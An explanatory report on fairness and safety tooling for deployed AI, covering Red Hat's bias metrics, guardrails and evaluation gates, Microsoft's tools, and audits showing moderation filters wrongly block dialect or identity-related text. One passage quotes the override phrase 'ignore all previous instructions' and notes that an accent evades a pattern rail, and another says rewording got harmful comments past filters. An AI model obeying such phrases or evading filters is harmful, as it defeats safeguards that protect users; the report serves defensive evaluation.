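Explanations are now less prominent in OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running models. Red Hat's *Overview of monitoring your AI systems* lists only two uses for TrustyAI, checking for bias and for data drift (changes in the incoming data). The page of the same name from Open Data Hub, the related open-source project, still includes explanations. Explanations are also harder to produce for language models. In *Navigating the Generative AI Landscape Responsibly* (2025), LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, describes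 explaining generative outputs as an open research area. It suggests explaining the surrounding system instead, such as why a guardrail blocked a prompt.

Red Hat's *Monitoring model bias* describes two metrics for deployed models. Statistical parity difference, a measure of demographic parity, is the rate of favourable outcomes in the potentially disadvantaged group minus the rate in the other group. The disparate impact ratio divides the first rate by the second. To set up either metric, a data scientist specifies the field that records the group, the two groups to compare, the favourable outcome, a threshold, and how many recent decisions to include. In Red Hat's example, the software checks 5,000 loan predictions and finds that the rates for male-identifying applicants and others differ by about 0.3 percentage points.

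Red Hat treats a difference between -0.1 and 0.1 in two groups' rates of favourable outcomes as reasonably fair. This range is too generous when few people get the favourable outcome. Suppose a bank approves 12% of men and 4% of women. The difference is 0.04 - 0.12 = -0.08, so the bank gets no warning. The ratio is 0.04 / 0.12 = 0.33, far below the limit of 0.8 that Red Hat gives as an example. Red Hat suggests that differences inside the range may come from sample size, but in 5,000 decisions split evenly between men and women, chance would almost never produce a gap of eight percentage points.

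### Setting up and testing a guardrail on OpenShift AI

TrustyAI's first guardrail service came from work with IBM Research and has been available since version 2.19 of OpenShift AI, according to Red Hat Research Quarterly. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* now calls the service a legacy feature and tells customers to use NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source framework. TrustyAI now supplies the operator, a program that installs and manages the guardrail server on a customer's machines.

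A rail in this framework is a single check that returns a yes or no about a piece of text. A configuration is a set of files that determines which rails run and when. One server can hold several configurations, so a bank could give its mortgage chatbot different rules from its staff assistant.

Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a sample configuration in which one rail uses Presidio, a personal-data detector, to find email addresses, phone numbers and people's names. Another rail uses regular expressions (text patterns) to find words such as "password" and numbers formatted like US Social Security numbers. The engineer loads the configuration and a short file requesting a guardrail server, which the TrustyAI Operator then starts.

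The engineer can then send sample messages to an address that runs the rails without calling a language model. The server allows "What is the capital of France?" but blocks "My name is John Smith" and "Here is my password for the system". It also blocks a message containing an email address, and its reply names the rail responsible, so the engineer knows which rule to adjust.

Red Hat presents these blocks as successes, and they are for a tool that must never receive personal data. But a bank's chatbot with the same configuration would reject any customer who gave a name, and the password pattern would also match "I forgot my password". The bank's impact assessment should determine which behaviour is right, but this procedure doesn't require one.

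After testing, the bank sends live chats to a different address on the server, which filters both the customer's message and the model's answer. If the bank changes the configuration, the service redeploys automatically.

Guardrails that match text patterns are easy to write, but attackers can easily evade them. Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) starts with a rail that blocks the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which an attacker can bypass by adding an accent to one letter. A longer list of patterns stopped three obvious attacks but missed four subtler ones. It also blocked four harmless questions, including one about turning off a webcam filter. A small classifier trained to recognise such attacks labelled 12 of the 13 sample prompts correctly, compared with five for the patterns.

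Thirteen hand-picked prompts can expose faults but can't show how common they are. To measure this, Red Hat Developer's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) uses EvalHub, Red Hat's open-source service for testing AI systems, to run both guardrails on public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts.

| | Text patterns | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
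| Attacks correctly blocked (true positive rate) | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly blocked (false positive rate) | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 14 ms | 45 ms |

The patterns were less accurate than blocking every message would have been. The published rates imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so blocking everything would have been about 57% accurate. The classifier is clearly better on this test and fast enough for a chatbot, though the slowest 5% of its checks took about 0.3 seconds or more. Red Hat Developer suggests using patterns for a few specific cases and the classifier for the rest.

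These results come from a vendor's tests on one laptop, using public test sets. The classifier's score would be too high if its makers had trained it on some of the same examples, and a bank's customers write different messages from those in a jailbreak collection. If the rates held for those customers, the classifier would wrongly block 23 of every 1,000 harmless messages.

The test also does not show who would send those 23 messages. The built-in guardrail benchmarks cover prompt injection and toxicity but do not compare groups. A deployer can add its own labelled prompts, so a bank could run one set for each group and compare the false positive rates, as fairness audits of filters do.

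### Microsoft's route from Fairlearn to Foundry

Microsoft researchers started Fairlearn in 2018, and it has been a community project since 2021. To compare a loan model's results across groups, it needs the predictions, the correct outcomes and each applicant's group. It can narrow a gap between groups, for example by choosing a separate approval threshold for each, although using different thresholds for men and women may itself be illegal in lending. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has a larger set of metrics and algorithms.

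Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox has a dashboard that combines fairness comparisons with other methods for examining a model. One method divides the data to find the kinds of cases where the model makes the most mistakes, and others produce explanations and counterfactuals. Like TrustyAI's early tools, most of these methods work best for a model that gives one definite answer for each row of a table.

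For language models, the company's main product is Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running AI applications that was called Azure AI Foundry until late 2025. *The Future of AI Is Responsible* (Priyanka, 2025), a guide by a Microsoft trainer, describes its filters, which check both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and rate the severity of each from 0 to 3. The filters take no action at level 0, may flag level 1 for review, often block level 2 and always block level 3. Developers can adjust the thresholds and turn on more classifiers for jailbreaks, indirect attacks, profanity and copyrighted material.

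Foundry also has safety evaluations, in which a language model grades an application's answers for the same kinds of harm, usually before release. Once the application is running, developers can monitor its behaviour over time and record a trace of the steps behind a single answer. If a bank's chatbot gave a customer the wrong interest rate, a trace could show whether it had retrieved an old document or misread the current one.

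Microsoft places all of this under its Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for its own teams. The version published in 2022 has three fairness goals: similar quality of service for different groups, fair allocation of resources and opportunities, and less stereotyping or demeaning content. Fairlearn suits the first two goals when a model makes decisions, and Foundry's filters help with part of the third. The tools help least with equal quality of service from a chatbot, because a filter won't flag worse loan advice for women than for men if the wording is polite.

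Priyanka gives the example of a hospital model trained mostly on scans of middle-aged white men, which might then miss tumours in women, children and people of color. But most of the safeguards in the guide are content filters, which would not detect a missed tumour. Fairness evaluation might, but the guide mentions it only briefly, among the features of Foundry's developer kit.

The old and new tools are also only loosely connected. For readers who want to monitor and trace an application, Priyanka links to the documentation for the older Responsible AI dashboard. That dashboard can help a team find where a classifier makes mistakes, but it is poorly suited to reviewing a chatbot's recent conversations with customers.

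### Why loan metrics don't carry over to chatbots

A loan model's records contain all the data needed to compute a group fairness metric. In TrustyAI's loan tutorial, one field records whether each applicant identifies as male, and the model predicts whether the applicant will repay, so it is simple to count the favourable predictions for each group. Metrics based on errors, such as the false positive rate, also require the actual outcome, which the bank learns when the borrower repays or defaults.

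A customer might ask the same bank's chatbot whether a recent job change will affect a loan application. The answer would be a paragraph, with no field marking it as favourable or unfavourable. Red Hat Developer's *Evaluation-driven development with EvalHub* (2026) points out that a model might answer one question in ten different ways, all of them arguably correct. The bank could count how many answers include a link to the application form, but this would miss bad advice in the rest of the paragraph.

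The bank often doesn't know who is asking, either. It could ask customers for their ethnicity, but many would reasonably refuse to tell a chatbot, and the bank would have to protect the data. Guessing ethnicity from names produces errors, which may be more common for some groups than others.

Standard bias benchmarks avoid both problems because their questions describe the people and come with correct answers. EvalHub's safety and fairness collection includes BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* explains that the test asks each question once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. For example, a question might mention a man and a woman in an engineering class and ask who struggled with the maths. If the question gives no more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks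 the woman has relied on a stereotype.

Stanford AIMS lists BBQ as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models well. A pass is therefore weak evidence about which model to choose, and even weaker evidence about a chatbot that answers mortgage questions. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and argues more broadly that benchmark makers should state what can and cannot be measured and connect their tests more carefully to real-world harms.

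LangFair, a Python package from the US health company CVS Health, uses the deployer's own prompts instead. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues described it in *LangFair* (2025). It has metrics for toxic and stereotyped answers, and counterfactual metrics that compare the answers to two versions of the same prompt. If a customer writes "My husband was refused a loan. What should he do?", LangFair can create a second version about a wife. It identifies the group from the wording of the prompt, so the bank doesn't need to know anything about the customer.

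One of these metrics, weak counterfactual sentiment parity, compares how often the two versions get a negative answer. Suppose the bank has 100 prompts that mention a man or a woman and collects 25 answers to each version, since a model's answers vary. That gives 2,500 answers about men and 2,500 about women. A sentiment classifier scores each answer for negative tone from 0 to 1, and answers above 0.5 count as negative. If 250 of the answers about men and 400 of those about women are negative, the result is:

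|250/2,500 - 400/2,500| = |0.10 - 0.16| = 0.06

The calculation is close to the one TrustyAI uses for loans, with a negative answer in place of a refused application. But a threshold can hide differences between scores on the same side of it. Suppose three answers about men score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, while three about women score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Only the 0.6 answer in each set counts as negative, so the weak metric is zero, even though the other two answers about women are more negative than those about men. LangFair's strict version compares the whole distributions. When the sets are the same size, this is equivalent to sorting each set, pairing the scores in order and averaging the gaps, which gives (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13.

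The bank should still read some of the answers, because tone is a weak substitute for quality and a cheerful answer may contain the wrong interest rate. The 2,500 answers also come from only 100 prompts, so the result is less certain than it would be with 2,500 different prompts. The counterfactual metrics work only for prompts that mention a group, so swapping "husband" for "wife" won't reveal that a customer gets worse advice because they write in a dialect.

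### Whether results pass between the parts

In an April 2026 list of open-source tools, LF AI & Data credits TrustyAI with supporting eight of nine dimensions of responsible AI, Fairlearn with two, and AI Fairness 360 with one. These counts measure breadth, but they don't show whether a result from one function affects another.

TrustyAI's bias monitoring does not intervene in a model's decisions by default. When a loan model's bias measurement falls outside the limits, the software changes a field in its output and shows the measurement on a chart. The model keeps approving and refusing loans until somebody acts. A bank's engineers could write a script that reads the field and sends an alert, but Red Hat's instructions end with viewing the chart.

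According to Techzine's *Red Hat AI 3.5 focuses on governance and shared GPUs*, EvalHub became generally available with that release and lets teams check models and agents for risks and link the results to compliance reports. Each benchmark can have a threshold, and a collection groups several benchmarks. Red Hat Developer's guide to collections (2026) recommends defining the criteria before running any tests. This makes it harder for a team to run many metrics and report only the ones its model passed, a habit that Deng and colleagues' 2026 review found among practitioners.

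A separate guide from Red Hat Developer (2026) explains how to connect EvalHub to GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. When someone proposes a change to the model or its prompts, GitHub starts the evaluation and waits up to an hour for the result. If the collection fails, GitHub blocks the change. A failed bias test can therefore stop a release if the customer has set up this gate and put bias tests in the collection.

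A failed bias test won't always make the collection fail, however. Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub* explains that the overall result is a weighted average. In the built-in safety and fairness collection, a toxicity test and an ethics test each have a weight of 3, while two tests of gender bias and stereotypes have a weight of 1. Suppose a bank builds its own collection with the same four weights, scored so that higher is better. A model scores 0.85 on the tests of toxicity and ethics but only 0.50 on both bias tests:

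(3 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 8 = 0.76

The model passes the overall threshold of 0.70. The report still shows the two low scores, but nobody has to read it before the release goes ahead. A bank that wants bias tests to be able to block a release should run them as a separate collection with its own pass threshold.

The sample GitHub setup also leaves gaps in guardrail testing. It runs the tests only when the model, the prompts or the test file changes, so a new guardrail configuration would go live untested unless the bank added its folder to the list of triggers. The setup also sends the test questions straight to the model, bypassing the guardrails. To find out what customers would experience, the bank has to run the same tests through the guardrail server too, and LF AI & Data suggests comparing the two sets of results.

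The bank should also check that the gate blocks a change when the model's scores miss the threshold. The GitHub guide describes a failed collection as enough to block a change. In Red Hat's manual, however, a job has the status "failed" when an error occurs, and whether the scores met the threshold is a separate result. An engineer can test this in a few minutes by setting a threshold that no model could reach, proposing a trivial change, and seeing whether it is blocked.

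The test file refers to a collection by name, so a new threshold takes effect in every release process that uses the collection. A compliance team can tighten a rule across the bank in one step. Someone can also loosen it without code review, so the bank needs to control who may edit collections.

EvalHub could bring LangFair into the same process. Red Hat Developer (2026) describes how a team can add an outside testing framework by writing one Python method and packaging the framework for the platform. The framework's scores then count towards the collection's result. The bank could use this to stop a release when answers about wives are too much colder than answers about husbands.

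An engineer still has to read the result, decide whether a filter would help and edit the guardrail configuration. This is probably best, because a bias score is rarely enough to work out how to fix the bias. If a chatbot gives colder answers about women, a stricter filter might block more questions that mention women and make the service worse for them. Stopping a release is a safer automatic response, because the previous version keeps running while someone investigates.

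Priyanka's guide presents Foundry's evaluations, filters and monitoring as features that support each stage of an application's life. It mentions no step in which an evaluation changes a filter or blocks a release, though it is a short introduction and might leave this out. Customers can write such a check using Foundry's developer kit. On this evidence, Foundry's parts share a platform and a company policy, but customers have to transfer results between them.

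### Criticism of the toolkits and how later tools respond

Wong, Madaio and Merrill examined 27 AI ethics toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023). They found that the guidance often spoke of involving affected people and thinking about society, but the tools mostly supported technical tasks for engineers and data scientists. The toolkits gave little advice on workplace power, such as what an engineer should do when a manager wants to launch a model that has failed a fairness test.

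A release gate partly solves the problem. If a failed test already blocks the launch, the engineer doesn't have to win that argument alone, and a manager who wants to override the gate has to do so openly. But someone still chose the tests, weights and thresholds. Red Hat wrote its bias-monitoring instructions for data scientists and included no step for asking loan applicants which errors would hurt them most. Microsoft's Standard goes further by requiring an impact assessment that identifies the people a system may affect. The later review of 226 tools suggests that the general pattern has lasted, since most of the tools that showed some evidence of having been checked were still for developers.

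Practitioners also had trouble with the technical work itself. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners to think aloud while using toolkits including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, then ran a survey. Participants needed more help applying general examples to their own field, explaining results to colleagues without technical training, and deciding with them what to do next.

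LangFair addresses the first need because a bank can test a model on its own customers' questions instead of adapting a tutorial about someone else's data. The team still has to choose the metric and decide whether a gap of 0.06 in negative answers matters. OpenShift AI makes testing easier to start because users can pick benchmarks from a list on a dashboard and set the pass mark with a slider. The slider's ease of use may encourage people to choose a pass mark they can't justify.

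Results are still hard to explain to colleagues. TrustyAI adds a plain-language sentence to each bias result, which is a good idea. In Red Hat's loan example, however, the sentence gives one group's likelihood of a good outcome as "-0.296764 percentage points lower" than the other's. A loan officer would have to notice the double negative to work out which group did better.

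## Audits that test safety filters with fairness metrics

Red Hat's benchmarks report one false positive rate for a guardrail, averaged over all its users. Several research teams have compared filters' errors between groups of people and found that widely used filters serve some groups worse than others. One team compared requests written in different dialects, while most audits of hate speech filters compare texts about different groups, so a filter could do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

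### The dialect audit of image filters

The most detailed audit, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026), tested whether filters for image generators treat the same request differently when it is written in another dialect of English. It began with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English. Of these, 2,216 were harmful and came from an existing benchmark with 14 categories, such as bloody content and drug crimes. The other 2,400 were based on captions from a public photo collection and described harmless scenes of subjects such as food, animals and landscapes.

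GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, rewrote each of the 4,616 prompts in African American English, Chicano English, Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. Because the requests are the same in every dialect, differences in error rates can't be due to one group asking for more harmful images.

The comparison is fair only if the rewriting preserved the meaning. To check this, Kim and colleagues had a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English, then compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's moderation service gave both texts the same verdict in 98.9% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both the same rating on a five-point scale of harm in 94.9% of pairs, and a third model judged that the content matched in 98.5%. Both texts in each pair were in standard English, so dialect bias in the scoring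 models couldn't distort the check. But no native speakers read the prompts, and back-translation can't show whether anyone would write them that way.

The audit covered three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives only the true positive rate for OpenAI's service because the service wrongly flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any dialect.

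| | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | NSFW-T: harmful prompts caught | LatentGuard: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmful prompts caught | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
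| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate rose from 15.58% in standard English to 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. One harmless prompt, which described a passenger train at a station, scored 0.15 for toxicity in its original wording but 0.93 in a Chicano English version that described the lights as "all glowing and stuff". But NSFW-T did better in Jamaican English than in standard English, wrongly flagging fewer harmless prompts and catching slightly more harmful ones.

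OpenAI's service erred in the opposite direction, missing slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects than in standard English, and about 100 more of the 2,216 in Jamaican English. Its low detection rate even in standard English may partly reflect a mismatch in risk categories, since more than a third of the prompts labelled harmful involve logos, cartoon characters or political subjects, which a general moderation service may not be meant to block.

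LatentGuard misses more harmful prompts in standard English than in dialect, and it wrongly flags about twice as many harmless prompts in African American English and Singlish as in standard English. Kim and colleagues describe the first difference by saying that LatentGuard "over-flags" harmful dialect prompts, but a filter should flag harmful prompts, so the problem is the ones it misses in standard English.

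### Dialect or merely unfamiliar text

A filter might perform poorly on any text unlike its training data. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts, adjusting the number until each misspelt prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured this distance using CLIP, a model that turns text into an embedding. They then subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect and called the difference the bias gap.

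For NSFW-T's false positives in Chicano English, the difference is 28.17 - (-0.12) = 28.29 percentage points. The typos made almost no difference, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the false positives. Five misspelt versions of the train prompt scored between 0.05 and 0.16, about the same as the original or lower.

The results for the other filters are less clear. Typos alone account for 2.79 of the 4.60 points that OpenAI's service lost in Jamaican English. They also raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, about as much as the dialects did or more. The typo control therefore supports the idea that dialect itself triggers wrong flags in NSFW-T, but much of the effect on the other filters could come from unfamiliar text.

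Typos also can't separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. The original harmless prompts were mostly lists of photographic keywords, which GPT-5.4 turned into chatty descriptions with phrases like "and stuff" that speakers of many kinds of English use. The harmless Chicano English prompts had a CLIP similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different standard prompts on the same subject. The audit's largest gap therefore comes from the rewrites that are least similar to their originals. Testing prompts written by Chicano English speakers, and adding a control in informal standard English, would show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

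The image generator was not the main source of the differences, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any guardrail produced about equally harmful images from prompts in every dialect. Kim and colleagues then added PromptGuard, which attaches a learned safety instruction to the prompt. With it, about 20% of harmless standard prompts produced an image that clearly departed from the request, compared with 40% to 50% of dialect prompts. Their measure doesn't distinguish censorship from a change of style or a drop in image quality.

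Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers images away from harmful concepts during generation, had a rate below 1% in every dialect. But it left more than half of the harmful images harmful, according to one image classifier, compared with 5% to 15% for PromptGuard. It probably treated dialects more evenly in part because it intervened less.

### Why balanced training closed the gap

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers of the same type as NSFW-T. One trained only on standard English averaged 95.0% accuracy across all the test prompts but 68.2% in its worst group. Each group consisted of either the harmful or the harmless prompts in one dialect. The classifier's false positive rate in the dialects differed from its standard English rate by 11.5 points on average. Its training data contained no harmless dialect prompts, so it had no examples showing that dialect features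 can appear in harmless requests.

They then compared three training methods on data that was 99.5% standard English. Ordinary training draws batches of 16 prompts at random and reduces the average loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. At this ratio, a dialect prompt appears about once every 12 or 13 batches. Group-balanced sampling draws equally from all 12 groups, so about 13 of the 16 prompts are in dialect. Because the data contains few dialect prompts, the classifier trains on the same ones many times.

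GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) uses the same balanced batches but also changes the objective. It gives each group a weight and, after each batch, multiplies that weight by exp(0.01 × the group's loss). This multiplies the weight by about 1.020 for a group with a loss of 2, and by about 1.001 for a group with a loss of 0.1. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Over many batches, training concentrates on the groups where the classifier does worst.

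| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.24 points |
| Group-balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.00 points |
| GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.93 points |

Balanced sampling accounts for 2.24 of the 2.31 points by which GroupDRO narrowed the gap, and the worst-group objective accounts for only 0.07. This makes sense if the original problem was too few dialect prompts, because once every batch contains plenty of them, putting extra weight on the worst group makes little further difference.

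However, the gap varied widely between the ten training runs, with standard deviations of about 6 points, so even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain at this ratio. There is firmer evidence that ordinary training was enough once 1% of the data, about 40 of roughly 4,150 prompts, was in dialect. The gap then fell to 0.12 points. Kim and colleagues consider it impractical to collect fully balanced data for marginalised dialects, but on this evidence a deployer might not need to.

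The test may have been too easy, though. The balanced classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, and the harmless and harmful prompts came from different sources. A classifier could have learned to recognise the photographic keywords in the harmless set rather than what makes a request harmful. Forty prompts might not be enough for a filter that classifies real users' requests.

Earlier work on other tasks also favours simple balancing. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing matched specialised methods and trained faster. They also found that knowing which group each example belongs to matters most when choosing between finished models. A company that rents its filter can therefore test several filters on each group and choose the best one.

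Balancing can create new problems when the groups' texts differ in content. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained toxicity filters on news comments and grouped the comments by the identity they mentioned. An ordinary filter scored 0.5% of harmless comments mentioning white people above 0.9. The share rose to 10.4% with reweighting in favour of rare groups and to 9.3% with GroupDRO. Both methods were better than the ordinary filter at ranking harmless comments about a group below toxic comments that mentioned no group. But under either method, a service that automatically removes anything scoring above 0.9 would have wrongly removed many more comments.

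### Flagging rates at four commercial services

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) audited moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, and Perspective, a toxicity-detection service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. It used public comments that mention one gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, plus 1,147 political comments from Reddit. For each service, it measured demographic parity between two groups, such as comments about heterosexual people and comments about people of other orientations.

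By this measure, Google's service was the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair. Sexual orientation produced the largest gaps at every service, including a difference of 13.2 percentage points in the share of comments flagged at OpenAI. But Google's results were close to those of a baseline that flagged comments at random, which gives every group the same flagging rate but can't distinguish harmful comments from harmless ones.

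A filter can also flag comments about one group more often than comments about another when its error rates are the same for both. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones for each group. If 100 of 1,000 comments about group A are harmful, and 300 of 1,000 about group B are, the filter flags 135 comments about group A and 305 about group B.

- Group A: 0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 900 = 135 flagged
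- Group B: 0.90 × 300 + 0.05 × 700 = 305 flagged

The flagging rates for the two groups differ by 0.17, even though the error rates are identical, because a larger share of the comments about group B is abusive. To make the flagging rates match, an engineer would have to let through more abuse of group B or block more harmless comments about group A.

The conflict is general. If a share p of a group's comments is harmful, the filter flags a share FPR + p × (TPR - FPR) of the group's comments, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When both rates are the same for two groups but p differs, the flagging rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) reaches the same result and calls the case where TPR equals FPR impractical. A safety filter in that case would flag harmless comments as often as harmful ones, as the random baseline does.

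Achara and Chhabra also used conditional statistical parity, which compares flagging rates only among comments that are similar in some relevant way. They used a classifier to select comments that were negative about the group mentioned. This removes some differences in content, but a negative comment isn't necessarily harmful. In the example above, suppose all the harmful comments and 200 of the harmless ones in each group are negative. The filter flags 100 of group A's 300 negative comments (33%) and 280 of group B's 500 (56%). The gap grows from 0.17 to about 0.23, even though the error rates are still equal.

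The main dataset included toxicity labels, so Achara and Chhabra could have compared error rates directly. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, did so for five services, including three of the same four. In their data, half of each group's comments were hateful, so unequal amounts of abuse couldn't explain the differences. They also used news comments, and their overall results for these were:

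| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service seemed fair by demographic parity largely because it flagged so much. On another dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Achara and Chhabra noticed that Google flagged far more comments than the other services and suggested that its broad list of sensitive topics was the reason.

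The choice of threshold can also change which service looks fair. Achara and Chhabra used 0.5, but Perspective's documentation recommended at least 0.7. At 0.7, Perspective came closer to parity while Google moved further away. The change affects only comments that score between the two thresholds. Suppose a filter flags 200 of 1,000 comments about men and 240 of 1,000 about women at 0.5. If 30 of the flagged comments about men and 70 of those about women score below 0.7, the higher threshold leaves 170 in each group and the gap disappears. If instead 70 of those about men and 30 of those about women score below 0.7, it leaves 130 and 210, and the gap doubles. Either way, the filter may miss more abuse, which demographic parity doesn't measure.

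Setting a separate threshold for each group isn't a dependable fix. Surana tried this on the ordinary filter. The gap in total error between comments mentioning white people and comments mentioning no group fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for comments mentioning Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Many of the harmless comments that the filter misclassified scored as high as toxic ones, so no threshold could separate them.

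Achara and Chhabra also found that rewording a harmful comment often got it past the filters.

### Which metric suits a filter

*Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021), a case study of a hate speech filter, bases the choice of fairness metric on which error the user considers worse. Someone who mainly wants protection from abuse should compare true positive rates across groups, and someone who fears losing legitimate speech should compare false positive rates, though most deployers need both comparisons.

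*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a philosophical argument against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It also points out that they conflict with calibration when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of harmful items. A filter is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of harm, so that, for example, 80% of comments with a score of 0.8 are harmful.

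Suppose a calibrated filter gives every comment a score of either 0.8 or 0.1 and flags those that score 0.8. Of 1,000 comments about group A, 200 score 0.8, and 40 of these are harmless. There are 760 harmless comments about group A, so the false positive rate is 5.3%. Of 1,000 comments about group B, 500 score 0.8, and 100 of these are harmless. There are 550 harmless comments about group B, so the false positive rate is 18.2%. A given score indicates the same probability of harm for both groups, but the filter is more than three times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it is about group B.

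The objection shows that unequal false positive rates don't prove a filter misreads one group's texts. But a deployer still needs to know these rates, because calibrated scores don't help people whose harmless messages are blocked. An overall average can also hide poor calibration on comments that mention a particular group. In Surana's tests, the ordinary filter's scores were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points overall, but 14.4 points on comments mentioning Jewish people.

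The dialect audit avoids much of this dispute because it uses the same harmful and harmless requests in each dialect. The base rates are therefore equal, and a difference in error rates can't come from a different mix of requests.

### Changing only the identity in a sentence

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the same idea to hate speech. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite, and filled each one with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the templates, 325 are hateful whichever group fills the gap, and 96 are harmless. They tested four large language models acting as classifiers, all of which had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full suite. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts.)

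For each template, Wang and Song took the error for one group and subtracted the average error for the other six. If a model misses the sentence about women but catches all six others, the result is 1. If it also misses three of the others, the result is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5. Averaging over all the hateful templates gives the excess miss rate caused by the identity word alone.

The excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points for Tencent's Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. The models' written explanations suggest why. Hy4 described a statement of contempt for women as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same statement about trans people an attack on a protected group. It made this distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they show that it applied different standards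 when describing sentences that differed only in the group named.

To try to reduce the gap, Wang and Song gave the model HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

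False positives followed a different pattern. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people in the full suite, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, its excess false-positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the gap in the full suite came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. HateCheck includes these slurs for only some groups. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of the model's 13 wrong flags on sentences about Black people.

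Wang and Song therefore attribute most of the false-positive gap to the make-up of the benchmark. Swapping identity words shows whether the word causes the error, but a deployer also needs to know whose messages get blocked. If Black users write reclaimed slurs more often than other users do, a filter that flags those slurs will block Black users more often, even if swapping identity words never changes its decisions. An auditor therefore needs a sample of each group's real messages as well as the swapped sentences.

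In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested specialised commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Wang and Song tested general language models in September 2026, so the type of system may explain the difference, and their results don't show that identity words are harmless in every filter.

### Tracing a language gap through a video filter

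Most of these audits examine only a filter's final decision. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) examined three stages of a system that screens TikTok videos for children. The system transcribes speech, reads on-screen text, and combines both with the video frames to decide whether to flag a clip. They rebuilt the system from its published description and tested it on 790 clips, of which 482 were in Vietnamese and 234 in English. The software couldn't identify the language of the other 74.

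The first gap arises before classification, when the system cuts each clip's text to its first 64 word pieces. Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character than English, so the limit removes a larger share of its text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip, a statistically significant difference.

Subasi and Chudziak next tried to predict each clip's language from the system's internal representations. The text part clearly encoded the language, while the video part had no detectable trace of it. The system therefore has information it could use to treat the languages differently, but this isn't in itself evidence of unfairness, since a model that reads several languages would be expected to represent them differently.

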